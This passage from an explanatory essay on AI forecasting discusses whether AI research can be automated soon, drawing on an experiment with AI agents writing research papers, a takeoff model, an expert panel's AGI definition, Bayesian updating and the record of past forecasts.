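Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, extrapolating from current measures would overstate progress on the open-ended parts of AI research, because nearly every measure that forecasters use comes from verifiable tasks.

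Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so that the answers weren't available to find, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, extra money for chips and full web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's. The researchers avoided ordinary peer review because it is erratic. When one major conference had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other.

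The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Each agent could ask other AI systems to review its drafts. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

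Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But stronger models have come out since, and some of the failures, such as leaving money unspent, look easier to fix than a lack of original ideas. METR's tests of evaluation design also suggest that models' judgement is improving.

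It is also uncertain whether AI companies need agents to do open-ended research. They might make enough progress by having agents improve whatever can be scored. AI as Normal Technology predicts that this would speed up narrow work, such as making models cheaper to run, but not lead to explosive progress. It concedes that progress may not depend on open-ended research.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, puts a number on the disagreement by changing the AI Futures Project's model. The new version splits research taste in two. One part is the skill of finding small experiments whose results hold up in large training runs, which a company can check. The other is the skill of choosing measures that reflect what people really want from a model, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project has taste improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at 2025's pace. If the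 hard-to-check part improves by only half a standard deviation, AI that matches top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029. If both parts improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027.

One assumption about hard-to-check work therefore moves the date by 20 months, and there is little data to base that assumption on. The August update from the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but the tasks were verifiable.

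### What the expert panel was asked

The panel's date of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its question was about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercially available system that

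- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

More than half of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed. An AI that replaced every researcher at Anthropic would not qualify if it did legal work poorly or cost too much, or if Anthropic kept it private.

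The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates exclude the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so the panel's overall median is somewhat later.

A person could accept the panel's date and still expect automated AI research by 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that matches top experts is more comparable to the panel's, but the two still differ by around 20 years. Timing may explain some of this gap, because the panel answered in April and May 2026, months before METR's report.

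### How far one result should move a forecast

A result is evidence for a forecast only if it is more likely when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If P is the chance that AI research will be automated soon, a is the chance of seeing the result in that case and b is the chance of seeing it otherwise, then the new chance is

Pa / (Pa + (1 − P)b)

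Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI research will soon be automated. An AI system is about to enter a programming contest, and the forecaster gives it a 95% chance of winning if automation is coming soon and an 85% chance if it isn't. A win raises the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.68), or 22%. If an agent instead attempts an open-ended research project, with a 60% chance of success if automation is coming soon and a 10% chance if it isn't, success raises the estimate from 20% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%.

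| Test | Chance of automation before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| Open-ended research project | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The contest win barely changes the forecast because the forecaster expected it with or without automated AI research. A loss would have changed the forecast more, since it was three times as likely without automation as with it. AI now wins contests regularly, so another win would also change it little.

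A surprising result isn't necessarily informative. Suppose an AI had a 10% chance of winning a contest if automation was near and a 9% chance if it wasn't. A win would be surprising in both cases, but it would raise a 20% forecast of near-term automation only to 22%. People who were amazed when AI first won a major contest therefore have reason to raise their forecasts only if they would have been less amazed had they believed that automation was near.

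With the same invented numbers, the two rejected papers would lower a forecaster's estimate from 20% to 10%. The forecaster should apply the rule only once for both papers, because the same model wrote them and they were rejected for the same weaknesses.

### What became of earlier forecasts

The main milestones of the past two years came in this order:

| Period | Contests | Codebase task suites | 50% time horizon | Developers and laboratories |
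|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | o3 rated around 2,700 on Codeforces | Best SWE-bench Verified score about 72% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about 50 minutes | Developers take 19% longer with AI in METR's trial |
| Second half of 2025 | OpenAI solves all 12 ICPC problems | Best SWE-bench Verified score reaches 81% | Claude Opus 4.5: about 5 hours | Anthropic's capability index starts to rise faster |
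| First half of 2026 | GrandCode comes first in three Codeforces rounds | OpenAI stops reporting SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours | Anthropic's researchers report a fourfold productivity gain |
| Second half of 2026 | OpenAI solves every problem at the AtCoder algorithm final | OpenAI stops recommending SWE-Bench Pro | About a work week, on new tasks | METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled; Google reports no acceleration |

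OpenAI's perfect ICPC score came in September 2025, about a month before Anthropic's index sped up. Everything in the table was improving at once, so almost any milestone would seem to predict a later one, and the order of these two is weak evidence that contest results give early warning. One sequence of events is also too little to show how long the delay usually is.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% in a 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In late 2025, the institute's median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is weak evidence of five years' progress in a few weeks, because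 the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, according to a note under the institute's post.

Time horizons also rose faster than people expected. By March 2026, Cotra thought January's guess of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low, and even the 80th percentile of that forecast had been only about 40 hours. In the spring, experts and superforecasters predicted that the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about three and a half hours. Before their survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

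Other forecasts were too high, including *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of that year, and the actual figure was 81%. Both predictions were above the roughly 84% that a model could reach by solving only the fair tasks. The faulty tasks can't fully explain *AI 2027*'s error, because the best model was still well below that limit, but they show how scores can stop rising for reasons unrelated to AI's ability.

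*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers. Its authors later lowered their estimate of the uplift at the scenario's starting point, so progress since then looked slow by comparison. In February 2026 they judged that, overall, their quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August they had raised this to between 70% and 90%. In November they concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

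Many older forecasts estimated when computers would match the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the compute needed to train a system like the brain, gave a median date of 2050. Davidson's later model of the same kind originally gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

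The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but its members' median dates were later. In December 2025, their new model predicted full automation of coding in about 2032, three to five years later than the old model had, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's help with research. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group expected the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.
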